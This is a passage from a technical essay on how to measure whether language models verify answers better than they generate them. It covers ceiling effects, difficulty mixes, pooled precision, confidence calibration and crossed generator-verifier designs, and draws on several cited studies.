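Their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, show how much the choice matters. When the models gave a written justification and a yes/no verdict, filtering raised the accuracy of both Qwen-1.5 4B and Qwen-2 7B by 2.36 percentage points. Qwen-1.5 4B started from 50% and Qwen-2 7B from 76%, so their relative gaps were 8.2% and 16.5%. The two models are equally good at checking themselves by the absolute measure, but Qwen-2 7B is about twice as good by the relative one. A comparison of odds falls in between, since filtering multiplied the overall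 odds of a right answer by 1.10 for Qwen-1.5 4B and by 1.15 for Qwen-2 7B.

Even at one value of *p*, different values of *t* and *f* can give the same gap. A stricter verifier with *t* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 also has a *J* of 0.4, but at *p* = 0.5 its filtering gap is 0.33, twice that of the verifier in the table. The filtering gap is larger because the stricter verifier accepts only 30% of the answers instead of 60%, but it also rejects half of the correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, so any report of a gap should also give *p*, *t* and *f*.

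### Why generators of middling strength gain most

These formulas assume that *p*, *t* and *f* are fixed within a question and that the verdicts on different answers are independent. Averages over questions of unequal difficulty may not follow the same curve. The formulas also assume that the generator keeps making the same kinds of mistakes as it improves, but in practice the kinds of mistakes change.

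Zhou and colleagues measured how much 15 generators improved when GPT-4o, as a fixed verifier, filtered their answers. On 181 maths problems that the generators solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, the gain was largest for generators of weak to medium strength. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points behind afterwards. The gain was also largest for weak to medium generators on knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning, and at most levels of difficulty.

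A verifier whose *t* and *f* never change would produce a peak of this kind. For filtering, the peak lies at *p* = 1/(1 + √(*t*/*f*)), which is 0.41 for the verifier in the table and lower for a better one. Zhou and colleagues instead attributed the peak to a change in the verifier's rates, because the mistakes of stronger generators are harder to spot. When Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier on maths, its error detection rate fell from 0.68 on answers by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 on answers by Qwen3-32B. In case studies, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

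Both explanations can be true, and the gain alone is not enough to tell them apart. The next table uses the two error detection rates just given, which make *f* 0.32 or 0.83. The other inputs, a *t* of 0.9 and two accuracies, are invented.

| Illustration: filtering gap with *t* = 0.9 | Errors easy to spot, *f* = 0.32 | Errors hard to spot, *f* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

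The gap falls by 0.23 from the top left to the bottom right. Raising *p* alone produces most of that fall, and so does raising *f* alone, so the decline can't be divided uniquely between the ceiling and the harder errors. The evidence that errors get harder comes from the error detection rates, which Zhou and colleagues reported in full.

The ceiling also affects Zhou and colleagues' comparison of a strong verifier with a weak one. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both produced gains of 0.1 or less on the easiest and the hardest problems. The researchers concluded that a larger verifier does not overcome the fundamental difficulties of verification on these problems. On easy problems, the ceiling partly explains the similar gains, because no verifier can add more than 0.1 if the generator is already right 90% of the time.

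Hard problems have no such limit, since a perfect filter would raise accuracy from 0.1 to 1 on any problem with at least one correct answer to keep. Low gains on these problems do point to weak verdicts. The balanced accuracies support this reading, as they levelled off at around 0.65 on maths problems with average pass rates of 0.1 to 0.3, even for verifiers that were better at solving such problems. However, a low gain doesn't indicate weak verdicts when all 64 answers to a problem are wrong, because a perfect verifier would reject them all and the paper's scoring rule would give it a gain of zero.

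### Three regimes on factual questions

Facts offer a different route to a gap that opens and closes. *The Future of Facts* describes three regimes:

1. The training data contain too little about a fact for the model either to state it or to verify it.
2. The model can verify the fact but cannot yet produce it, so there is a gap.
3. The model does both reliably, and the gap closes.

Part of the evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they learned to generate them. The gap then usually shrank as both abilities approached their maximum, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept a gap throughout. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it could not be used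 to tell which regime a model was in.

For frontier models, whose training data are secret, the researchers used public records from 2002 to 2024. They assumed that S&P 500 closing prices had the most coverage, basketball scores less, and winning lottery numbers the least. As events went from older to more recent, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash passed through the regimes in the expected order, and did so earlier on topics with more coverage. They never fully reached the third regime on lottery numbers.

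The regimes here are ordered by coverage of the facts, not by model size. One model can show no gap on old lottery draws, a wide gap on basketball games from 2013 and almost none on recent share prices. When models of different sizes are compared on a single set of facts, the small model may therefore be in one regime and the large model in another. Extending a rising or falling trend beyond the models tested would be a mistake.

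Convergence is also partly a ceiling effect. Two scores that both approach 100% must approach each other, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The order in which the abilities appear is better evidence that facts are easier to verify than to produce, because it does not depend on scores near the top of the scale.

The floor matters as much when the models vary in size. *The Future of Facts* reports that smaller models in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families have wider gaps, averaged over the three topics. These raw gaps are balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy, with no correction for guessing. The last two columns below replace balanced accuracy with *J*, calculated from the published acceptance and rejection rates.

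| Model | Generation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | *J* | *J* minus generation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

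The raw gap widens as models shrink, even though the smaller models are worse at both tasks. With *J*, the trend disappears for Gemini and reverses for GPT. The results differ because balanced accuracy changes only half as fast as *J*, so when both abilities decline together, the generation score falls further than balanced accuracy.

The near-zero values in the last column do not show that the two abilities are equal. On both *J* and generation accuracy, 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect skill, but 0.45 on one may not mean the same as 0.45 on the other. GPT 5.4 nano is also a doubtful case. It often refused to answer generation questions, so its zero does not measure its knowledge alone, and lack of knowledge cannot explain why it does worse than guessing as a verifier.

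### Sudoku: a floor or a missing skill?

Sudoku should be easier to verify than to solve, because checking a filled grid takes only a few simple rules. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with one solution. They expected a clear gap but found one only in some of the largest models.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Relative gap (%) |
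|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.61 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | 16.99 | 20.81 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | −0.84 | −36.12 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | 5.5 | 6.87 |

The low accuracies suggest a floor effect. At *p* = 0.01, a verifier with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4 would double the odds of a right answer but add less than one percentage point to accuracy. A gap near zero in the smallest models is therefore stronger evidence against a good verifier than against a mediocre one.

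Song and colleagues proposed instead that the smaller models cannot verify. Checking a sudoku grid is simpler than solving it but still takes some reasoning and planning. The models have also probably seen many checked maths solutions in training but few checked sudokus. The researchers said they did most of this analysis after seeing the results.

Their own table is a good test because three models start from nearly the same accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B goes from 1.68% to about 7.2%, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 4.5. Llama-3 70B, at 1.63%, gets worse. Qwen-2 7B starts slightly higher, at 2.09%, and gains nothing, although the same proportional increase in odds would have added almost seven percentage points. A floor in generation cannot explain such different results at nearly the same starting accuracy. The comparison supports the view that some of these models lack the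 skill to verify, at least with the prompts used. It does not show that the skill comes from size, because Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B are equally large.

The relative gap for Llama-3 70B is so far from its absolute gap that it needs explaining. On each question, the relative gap cannot exceed 1 but can be very negative when *p* is close to 1. Suppose 127 of the 128 answers to a puzzle are right and the filter keeps only the wrong one. Then *p* = 127/128 and *q* = 0, so the relative gap is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = −127. In an average over 288 puzzles, this puzzle lowers the relative gap by 44 percentage points but the absolute gap by only a third of a point. A single puzzle like this could produce a figure as extreme as the one in the table. When every answer to a question is right, the relative gap is zero divided by zero, so the researcher also has to decide how to count that question.

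### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists ran into this difficulty when they compared groups of people on different tests. *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit* (Chapman and Chapman, 1973) discussed studies in which patients with schizophrenia fell further behind healthy people on one test than on another. A test that separates strong from weak performers more sharply will show a larger difference between any two groups of unequal general ability, and the patients did worse on most tests. The larger gap could therefore appear without a specific deficit in the ability behind the first test, though researchers were inclined to read it as evidence of one.

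Chapman and Chapman called this property *discriminating power*. It depends on a test's reliability and difficulty. If people pass a question with probability *p*, the variance of their scores on it is *p*(1 − *p*), the same factor that appears in the best-of-2 gain. Questions that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot separate the groups.

In a study of language models, a small and a large model correspond to the patients and the healthy people, and judging and critiquing correspond to the tests. If the judging task is nearly solved and the critique task is of medium difficulty, the large model will have a bigger lead in critiquing scores even if its advantage in ability is the same for both. Chapman and Chapman recommended matching the tests in difficulty and reliability before comparing the groups. A researcher could do the same by choosing judging and critique questions on which a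 reference model scores about equally well.

Loftus (1978), in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, made the more general point that an interaction, meaning that one factor has a larger effect at some levels of another, may disappear when the experimenter transforms the scale. Experimenters observe the probability of a correct response but usually want to draw conclusions about an underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. If the relationship between the two is curved, equal differences in memory strength can produce unequal differences in probability.

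A claim that a gap grows or shrinks with model size is a claim about this kind of interaction. Suppose two abilities both follow an S-shaped logistic curve as models grow, and verification is always two units higher than the other ability on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Illustration | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, log-odds | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Verification, log-odds | −2 | 1 | 5 |
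| Generation score | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Verification score | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Gap in scores | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores pass through stages that closely resemble the three regimes, although the distance between the abilities stays constant on the other scale. Only a theory of the task can justify treating either scale as the true one. Loftus recommended placing more trust in interactions where the lines cross, because no transformation that preserves the order of the scores can remove a crossing. If critiques select worse answers than verdicts do in small models but better answers in large ones, that reversal is much safer evidence than a narrowing gap.

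### Scales, reference lines and exclusions

For best-of-2, the simplest correction is to divide the gap by the gap a perfect judge, or *oracle*, would achieve on the same answers. The oracle's gap is *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio is *J* under the assumptions above. The share of mixed pairs in which the judge picks the right answer gives the same information, since it should equal (1 + *J*)/2.

Saunders and colleagues plotted an oracle line for their four synthetic tasks. It shows that on RACE, the multiple-choice reading task, critiques selected answers almost as well as a perfect judge could, which affects how to interpret the CD gap there. If *J*_D and *J*_C are the skills implied by the discriminator's and the critic's selections, the CD gap is *p*(1 − *p*)(*J*_D − *J*_C). With *J*_C = 1 and *J*_D fixed at an invented 0.4, the gap is −0.15 at *p* = 0.5 and −0.054 at *p* = 0.9. It would appear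 to close as the generator improved, even if neither skill changed. The sign of the gap is more reliable than its size, since *p*(1 − *p*) is never negative.

For filtering, log-odds are a better match. A verifier with fixed rates multiplies the odds of a right answer by *t*/*f* at any *p*, so the gap in log-odds is always ln(*t*/*f*). For best-of-2, the gap in log-odds is only approximately constant. With *J* = 0.4, choosing between two answers multiplies the odds by 1.42 at *p* = 0.1 and by 1.63 at *p* = 0.9, so the gap would still appear to rise slightly with scale. Log-odds also have no finite value at 0% or 100%, so GPT 5.4 nano's generation score could not appear on such a plot.

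Rescaling cannot recover information that the answers do not contain. If the measured best-of-2 gap is uncertain by 0.02, the estimate of *J* is uncertain by 0.08 at *p* = 0.5, by 0.22 at *p* = 0.9 and by about 2 at *p* = 0.99. It is better to design the test so that *p* is not close to 0 or 1. Saunders and colleagues adjusted their synthetic tasks, for instance by changing the number of digits in an addition, so that they were difficult but possible for most models. The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model still could not do the task at all.

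If a test includes such models, it is reasonable to exclude them, but the choice of which to exclude can create a trend. Suppose five models have accuracies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a constant *J* of 0.4. Their best-of-2 gaps are 0.036, 0.084, 0.10, 0.084 and 0.036. The gap rises with scale if the researcher drops the two strongest models as saturated, and falls if the researcher drops the two weakest as incapable. Researchers should therefore choose the exclusion rule before seeing the gaps and apply it at both ends, for example by requiring an accuracy between 0.1 and 0.9 or a minimum number of mixed pairs.

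Zhou and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to questions instead of models. They computed *t* only on problems that every generator solved at least once in 64 attempts, and the error detection rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. All generators are then compared on the same problems, and none has an undefined rate. The drawback is that the set of problems depends on which generators are included. One generator that rarely makes mistakes can remove most of the easy problems from the comparison, along with much of the evidence about how well the verifiers detect other generators' errors.

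## The mix of easy and hard questions

Two test sets with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how much a judge can improve on the generator. If the generator has a 50% chance on every question, a perfect judge that chooses between two answers raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75. If the generator always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, the same judge gains nothing, because the two answers to each question are either both right or both wrong. Correcting a gap for average accuracy therefore does not make the two sets comparable.

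### The same average with less room

On a single question, a perfect judge's best-of-2 gain is *p*(1 − *p*). Its average over all questions is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*),

where *p̄* is average accuracy and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across questions. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the less any judge can gain.

A change in this spread can look like a change in skill. Suppose a small model has *p* = 0.5 on every question, and a large one has *p* = 0.95 on half of them and 0.25 on the rest, which averages 0.6. If *J* is 0.4 for both, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.047. A researcher who divides each gap by *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) would wrongly conclude that *J* had halved, from 0.40 to 0.20. Dividing each gap by the gain a perfect judge would make on the same pairs of answers gives 0.40 for both models.

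Strong models on grade-school maths come close to the extreme case. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports on three open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which each wrote four answers to GSM8K problems. All four answers agreed in 1,082 of 1,170 instances, and only one of those unanimous answers was wrong. A majority vote was right in 96.9% of instances, and at least one of the four answers was right in 99.0%. Any other selection method could therefore gain at most 2.1 points over the vote, or 24 instances. The researchers did not run their verifier on these models.

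The same figures show how much the questions varied in difficulty. At least 92% of single answers were right, so if every question had been equally hard, all four answers would have been wrong in about one in 30,000 instances, but they were all wrong in about one in 100.

### Precision pooled over questions

Verifier gain has a related problem. It uses precision to estimate the benefit of drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. In their appendix, Lu and colleagues calculate precision from the solver's overall accuracy and the overall values of *t* and *f*, which pools the answers to all the questions in a data set. But resampling happens one question at a time, so its long-run accuracy is the average of the precisions on the individual questions, which is usually lower than the pooled precision.

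| Illustration, *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 | Every *p* = 0.5 | Half 0.9, half 0.1 | Half 1, half 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-2 gap, perfect judge | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-2 gap, this verifier | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Verifier gain from pooled precision | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Long-run gain from resampling | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The pooled figure is the same in every column, although the real gain falls to zero. Pooled precision gives more weight to questions on which the verifier accepts more answers, and these tend to be the easy ones. If *a* is the acceptance rate on a question and π is the precision on it, then

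pooled precision − average π = Cov(*a*, π)/*ā*,

where *ā* is the average acceptance rate. The two agree only if acceptance and precision are uncorrelated across questions.

The error is largest for a verifier that recognises easy questions and ignores the answers. On the set in the last column, it accepts every answer to the easy half and rejects every answer to the hard half. Its pooled *t* is 1, its pooled *f* is 0, its precision is 1 and its verifier gain is 0.5. But the actual gain from resampling is 0, because the generator always answers the easy questions correctly and never answers the hard ones correctly. The verdicts can't help choose an answer, though they could help someone decide which questions to give to an expert.

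Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain against actual resampling. They used the three smallest models from each of four families and tried all 12 × 12 pairs of solver and verifier. The solver answered each problem repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten attempts, and kept the last attempt if the verifier rejected them all. They then compared the actual improvement with verifier gain for each pair, averaged over the data sets. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a measure of long-run improvement. For example, on a question where the verifier accepts one answer in ten, it rejects all of the first three attempts 73% of the time, and all ten 35% of the time.

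Correlation is a weak check on this error, because it would be perfect even if verifier gain were always twice the real improvement. The test supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models on one collection of tasks, but gives less reason to trust the size of the gain or to compare it between tasks.

Lu and colleagues compare tasks and conclude that some, including 3-SAT, are inherently easier to verify. They drew the numbers of variables and clauses in their 3-SAT problems at random between two and eight. Mixing sizes this way could inflate the pooled gain, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their sudoku puzzles all had 12 empty cells and also showed high gains.

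A researcher can avoid the problem by collecting several answers per question and calculating precision on each question before averaging, as Zhou and colleagues did in *Variation in Verification*. Collecting one answer per question takes less compute, but the researcher then cannot tell a verifier that recognises good answers from one that recognises easy questions.

### Good answers or easy questions

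Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) used a thought experiment to illustrate the same confusion in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a given confidence are right that share of the time, but they are useless for choosing between two answers to the same question because both answers get the same score.

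Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore proposed *within-question discrimination*, which measures how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong answer to the same question, across all such pairs. They compared it with calibration for four ways of getting a confidence score, using nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. They then used each score to weight a majority vote and measured how many fewer answers this needed than an ordinary vote.

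| Confidence score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the written response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of stating 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score saved the fewest answers. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination, or how well each separates right from wrong answers to the same question, gave the same order as ranking them by answers saved. With only four scores, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. But the match fits how a weighted vote works, since it only compares answers to the same question.

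In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on how concentrated a model's probabilities are as it writes each token, or piece of a word, using five models on two mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions. For one such score, the area under the ROC curve was 0.80 when they pooled all answers, but 0.58 for pairs of answers to the same question. For Gemma4-26B the figures were 0.76 and 0.50, so the score looked fairly good when pooled even though it was no better than chance at picking the right answer to a given question.

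Pooled areas behave this way because almost every pair of a right and a wrong answer comes from two different questions. If each of *n* questions has the same number of answers, at most 1/*n* of these pairs come from a single question, which is about 3% for a contest of 30 problems. The best-of-2 gain is proportional to 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the area for answers to the same question. Using the pooled area of 0.80 instead of the same-question area of 0.58 would therefore overstate the gain almost fourfold.

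Much of the difference comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. On questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* compares how well the score ranks questions by accuracy (0.67) with how well it ranks answers to the same question (0.62). The 95% interval for the difference between these values included zero. These scores are produced while the model writes an answer. A verifier that reads the finished answer may be better at ranking answers to the same question, so the fourfold figure may not apply to discriminators in general.

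Averaging over questions also requires choosing weights. For Qwen3-8B, the within-question area was 0.67 when every question with mixed answers counted equally and 0.63 when every pair counted equally. Weighting by pairs is right for predicting a best-of-2 gain, because the number of mixed pairs from a question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The best-of-2 procedure of Saunders and colleagues applies these weights automatically.

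### What changes with difficulty

The illustrations so far have held *t* and *f* constant across questions. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they are constant. They collected 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. Fifteen models, 14 of them open, wrote 64 answers to each. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate over the 15 models. The same models then acted as verifiers on eight of each generator's answers, four right and four wrong where possible.

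When the researchers divided the problems into quarters by difficulty, *t* rose steadily as problems became easier, in all three subjects and all model families. The error detection rate, 1 − *f*, showed no clear trend. The same verifier therefore gets a lower *J* on a test with more hard questions, mainly because it rejects more correct answers. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which reason at length before a verdict and also detected errors better on easier problems.

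The error detection rate may look flat across difficulty levels because the mix of generators producing the errors changes. Wrong answers to easy problems come more often from weak generators, whose mistakes are easier to spot. This would raise the detection rate on easy problems and could mask a tendency for difficulty itself to make errors easier to detect.

Verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems partly because they solve the problem themselves and get it wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct answer because it didn't match.

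Zhou and colleagues measured how common this is by sampling 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and having GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning about them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, and the share rose with difficulty. This supports the explanation but leaves most false rejections unexplained. The figure also lacks a comparison with answers that GPT-4o accepted. And a mistake in the reasoning doesn't show that a failed solution caused the rejection, because a verifier that rejects a correct answer will often state something false whatever the cause.

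This way of checking also explains why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions. If a question has three options, and a verifier always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct answer, so *t* = 0. A generator's wrong answer matches the verifier's half the time, so *f* = 0.5 and *J* = −0.5. With ten options, *f* is 1/9 and *J* is −1/9. On open maths questions, wrong answers seldom match, so *J* is close to zero. A verifier that can't solve the problem can therefore get different scores depending on the question's format.

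### One trend or three

Difficulty also affects how verification improves with a verifier's ability to solve problems. Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy, averaged over all problems, rose almost linearly with that ability. When they split the problems into ten bands by average pass rate, the relationship was nearly linear only in the middle bands.

| Average pass rate of the problems | How balanced accuracy changed with the verifier's own pass rate |
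|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 (hard) | Levelled off after early gains in maths, flat in the other subjects |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 (easy) | Rose steadily up to a pass rate of about 0.9, then steeply |

On maths problems with average pass rates of 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model must be fairly good at solving problems before it can reliably verify answers to hard ones. It may be that none of their models were good enough, so this pattern may not hold for stronger models.

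The pass-rate scale may explain much of the steep rise on easy problems. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so models of quite different ability cluster at the right-hand end. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates near 1, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Harder problems would probably show a difference in their solving ability too. Zhou and colleagues point to another cause, which may also contribute. A model may solve a problem and still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

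In a study of scale, the choice of questions can determine the shape of the trend. With the same models and prompts, verification would improve steadily with ability on a set of mostly medium problems but stall on a set of hard ones.

### Difficult for whom?

Grouping questions by their average pass rate over many models puts the same questions in each band for every model, but *p* still differs between models. A problem with an average of 0.45 may have *p* = 0.9 for a strong generator and 0.1 for a weak one, so ceiling and floor effects can still occur within a band. The average also depends on which models are included. Adding a few weak models makes every problem count as harder, so a "hard" problem in one paper may be "medium" in another.

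The alternative is to define difficulty by the pass rate of the generator under study, as Zhou and colleagues did when they compared a strong verifier with a weak one. This fixes *p* but changes the questions, because the problems a strong model solves half the time are harder than those a weak model does. Common bands are suited to testing whether larger models judge the same material better, and a model's own pass rate to testing whether its judging keeps up on problems it can barely solve. A trend that appears under only one definition of difficulty should be reported as holding only under that definition.

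Both definitions require known answers. For questions without them, Zhou and colleagues tried measuring difficulty by how much a model's answers disagree. They drew eight answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and divided the entropy of the distribution of final answers by its maximum, log 8. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all differ. Their main findings on difficulty and on the verifier's ability held up with this measure. However, it wrongly counts a question as easy if the model makes the same mistake every time.

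### Bins made from the same answers

Sorting questions by difficulty using a handful of answers, then scoring accuracy on those same answers, creates spurious differences between the groups. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is *p* = 0.5 on every question, and the researcher draws four answers to each. By chance, 31% of the questions will have at most one right answer and land in the "hard" bin, with an average measured accuracy of 0.20. Another 31% will have at least three right answers and an average measured accuracy of 0.80.

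Suppose a judge then flips a coin to choose between two fresh answers to each question. The chosen answers are right half the time in both bins. If the researcher takes G from the original answers and D from the fresh ones, the GD gap is +0.30 on "hard" questions and −0.30 on "easy" ones. Judging appears to help most where generating is hardest, even though the judge has no skill and the questions are all equally hard. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated.

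Sampling error should have little effect on Zhou and colleagues' common bands, which rest on 960 answers per problem. That many answers keeps the standard error of the average below 0.02. With 64 answers from one generator, it can reach 0.06, which is enough to move a problem into the next band when bands are 0.1 wide. But Zhou and colleagues calculate accuracy before and after filtering from the same answers, so most of the error cancels out of the gain. Smaller studies can use half of the answers to set the bands and the other half to calculate the scores, or they can set the bands using other models' answers.

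### Tasks tuned to the models

Researchers can control the difficulty of synthetic tasks, but tuning a task to suit most models, as Saunders and colleagues did, sets only the average difficulty for the group. Difficulty can still vary between questions and between models. Adding digits to the sums, for example, would make the gap peak at a larger model size. Any rise or fall in the gap with scale is therefore shown only for the chosen difficulty setting, and a convincing test would repeat the measurement at several settings.

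A small GD gap on these tasks may partly reflect what the discriminator's training rewarded. For each model size, Saunders and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer. They trained the discriminator on 100,000 examples, exactly half with a wrong answer. Since each question normally came with only one answer, hard questions would mostly be labelled "wrong" and easy ones "right". A discriminator could therefore do quite well in training by recognising hard questions, such as sums with many carries. This does not help in best-of-2, where the discriminator chooses between two answers to the same question. Training on both right and wrong answers to each question would remove the shortcut.

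### Reporting by difficulty

An average over questions can even reverse the direction of a trend if a study keeps, for each model, only the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. These will mostly be easy questions for a small model and hard ones for a large model.

| Illustration | Hard | Medium | Easy | Average *J*, own mix | Average *J*, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
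| Small model, *J* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Small model, share of questions | 20% | 20% | 60% | | |
| Large model, *J* | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Large model, share of questions | 60% | 20% | 20% | | |

The large model is the better judge at every level of difficulty, but its average is 0.19 lower. Its average becomes the higher one when each level has the same weight for both models. The weights can differ between levels, for example to match the mix of questions expected in a particular use, but the researcher should choose them before seeing the results and apply them to every model. If different reasonable weights give opposite trends, the researcher should report the result for each level, because no single average can represent them.

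Reweighting works only at difficulty levels where every model has some questions that it answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. It also leaves differences within each level, because a level defined by the average of many models can still contain some questions that one model always solves and some that it never solves. So a report should include the distribution of *p* for each model and, for each difficulty level, *t*, *f*, the gap, and the gap of a perfect judge on the same answers.

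## Whose answers are judged: the model's own or a fixed set

Even when every model gets the same questions, a researcher can either have each model judge its own answers or have all of them judge one fixed set. The two designs can produce different trends from the same models.

If each model judges its own answers, the result shows whether its ability to check answers keeps up with its ability to write them. A developer needs to know this before using each new model to help people review that model's work. But two things change as models get larger, which Saunders and colleagues called "two competing trends". The discriminators improve, while the flawed answers may become harder to judge. If every model judges the same fixed set of answers, only the judge changes, so a rising score shows better judging, at least of those answers.

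### One grid, several trends

A *crossed design* covers both cases by having every verifier judge every generator's answers. Suppose three models have these error detection rates.

| Illustration: error detection rate | Small generator | Medium generator | Large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Medium verifier | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Large verifier | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

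Detection rises by 0.15 with each step up in verifier size and falls by 0.15 with each step up in generator size. On the small generator's answers, detection rises from 0.50 to 0.80 as the verifier gets larger. If the large model judges every set, detection falls from 0.80 to 0.50 as the generator gets larger. When each model judges its own answers (the diagonal), detection stays at 0.50. Someone who saw only the diagonal could conclude that larger models are no better at spotting errors, although the large verifier beats the small one by 0.30 on every set.

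If each step up in model size raises the self-judging rate by *b* through the verifier and lowers it by *g* through the generator, the rate changes by *b* − *g* per step. A rate that stays flat across model sizes may mean that two large effects cancel or that neither exists.

The right cell depends on which model will check which. A developer who has the large model check its own work should expect it to catch half of the errors. A developer who trusts only the small model and uses it to check the large one should expect it to catch a fifth (0.20). That figure does not appear on the diagonal, where each model judges its own answers, or in results from a fixed set written by the small model.

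Fixed sets also become outdated. The large verifier's score of 0.80 on the small generator's answers tells us little about how well it would catch the errors that current models make, and the next larger verifier would reach 0.95, leaving almost no room to measure progress. Later models may also train on a set once it is public. Researchers can add answers from each new generator and keep the old ones, so that old and new verifiers can still be compared on some of the same answers.

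With 15 models, a full grid has 225 cells, but each model writes its answers only once, so the extra cells require only more verdicts. A smaller version needs 43 cells: one model judges all the models' answers, all the models judge that model's answers, and each model judges its own. This is enough to separate the verifier's effect from the generator's if the two effects are additive, as they are in the illustration.

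### What the real grids show

In Zhou and colleagues' grid of 15 models, nearly every verifier detected a smaller share of errors as the generators became stronger, in all three subjects. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell to 0.17 on answers by Qwen3-32B. True positive rates rose only slightly with generator strength, because most were already above 0.7.

That rise cannot make up for the loss. *J* equals *t* plus the error detection rate minus 1, and *t* is at most 1, so *J* cannot exceed the error detection rate. On Qwen3-32B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B therefore had a *J* of at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer.

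Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning models, with a much larger verifier (Qwen3-235B) and with other prompts. To explain it, they had a separate language model look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in the generators' solutions. It found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators. That model may also have overlooked more errors in the stronger generators' work, but surface errors should be the easiest to spot, so the explanation is plausible.

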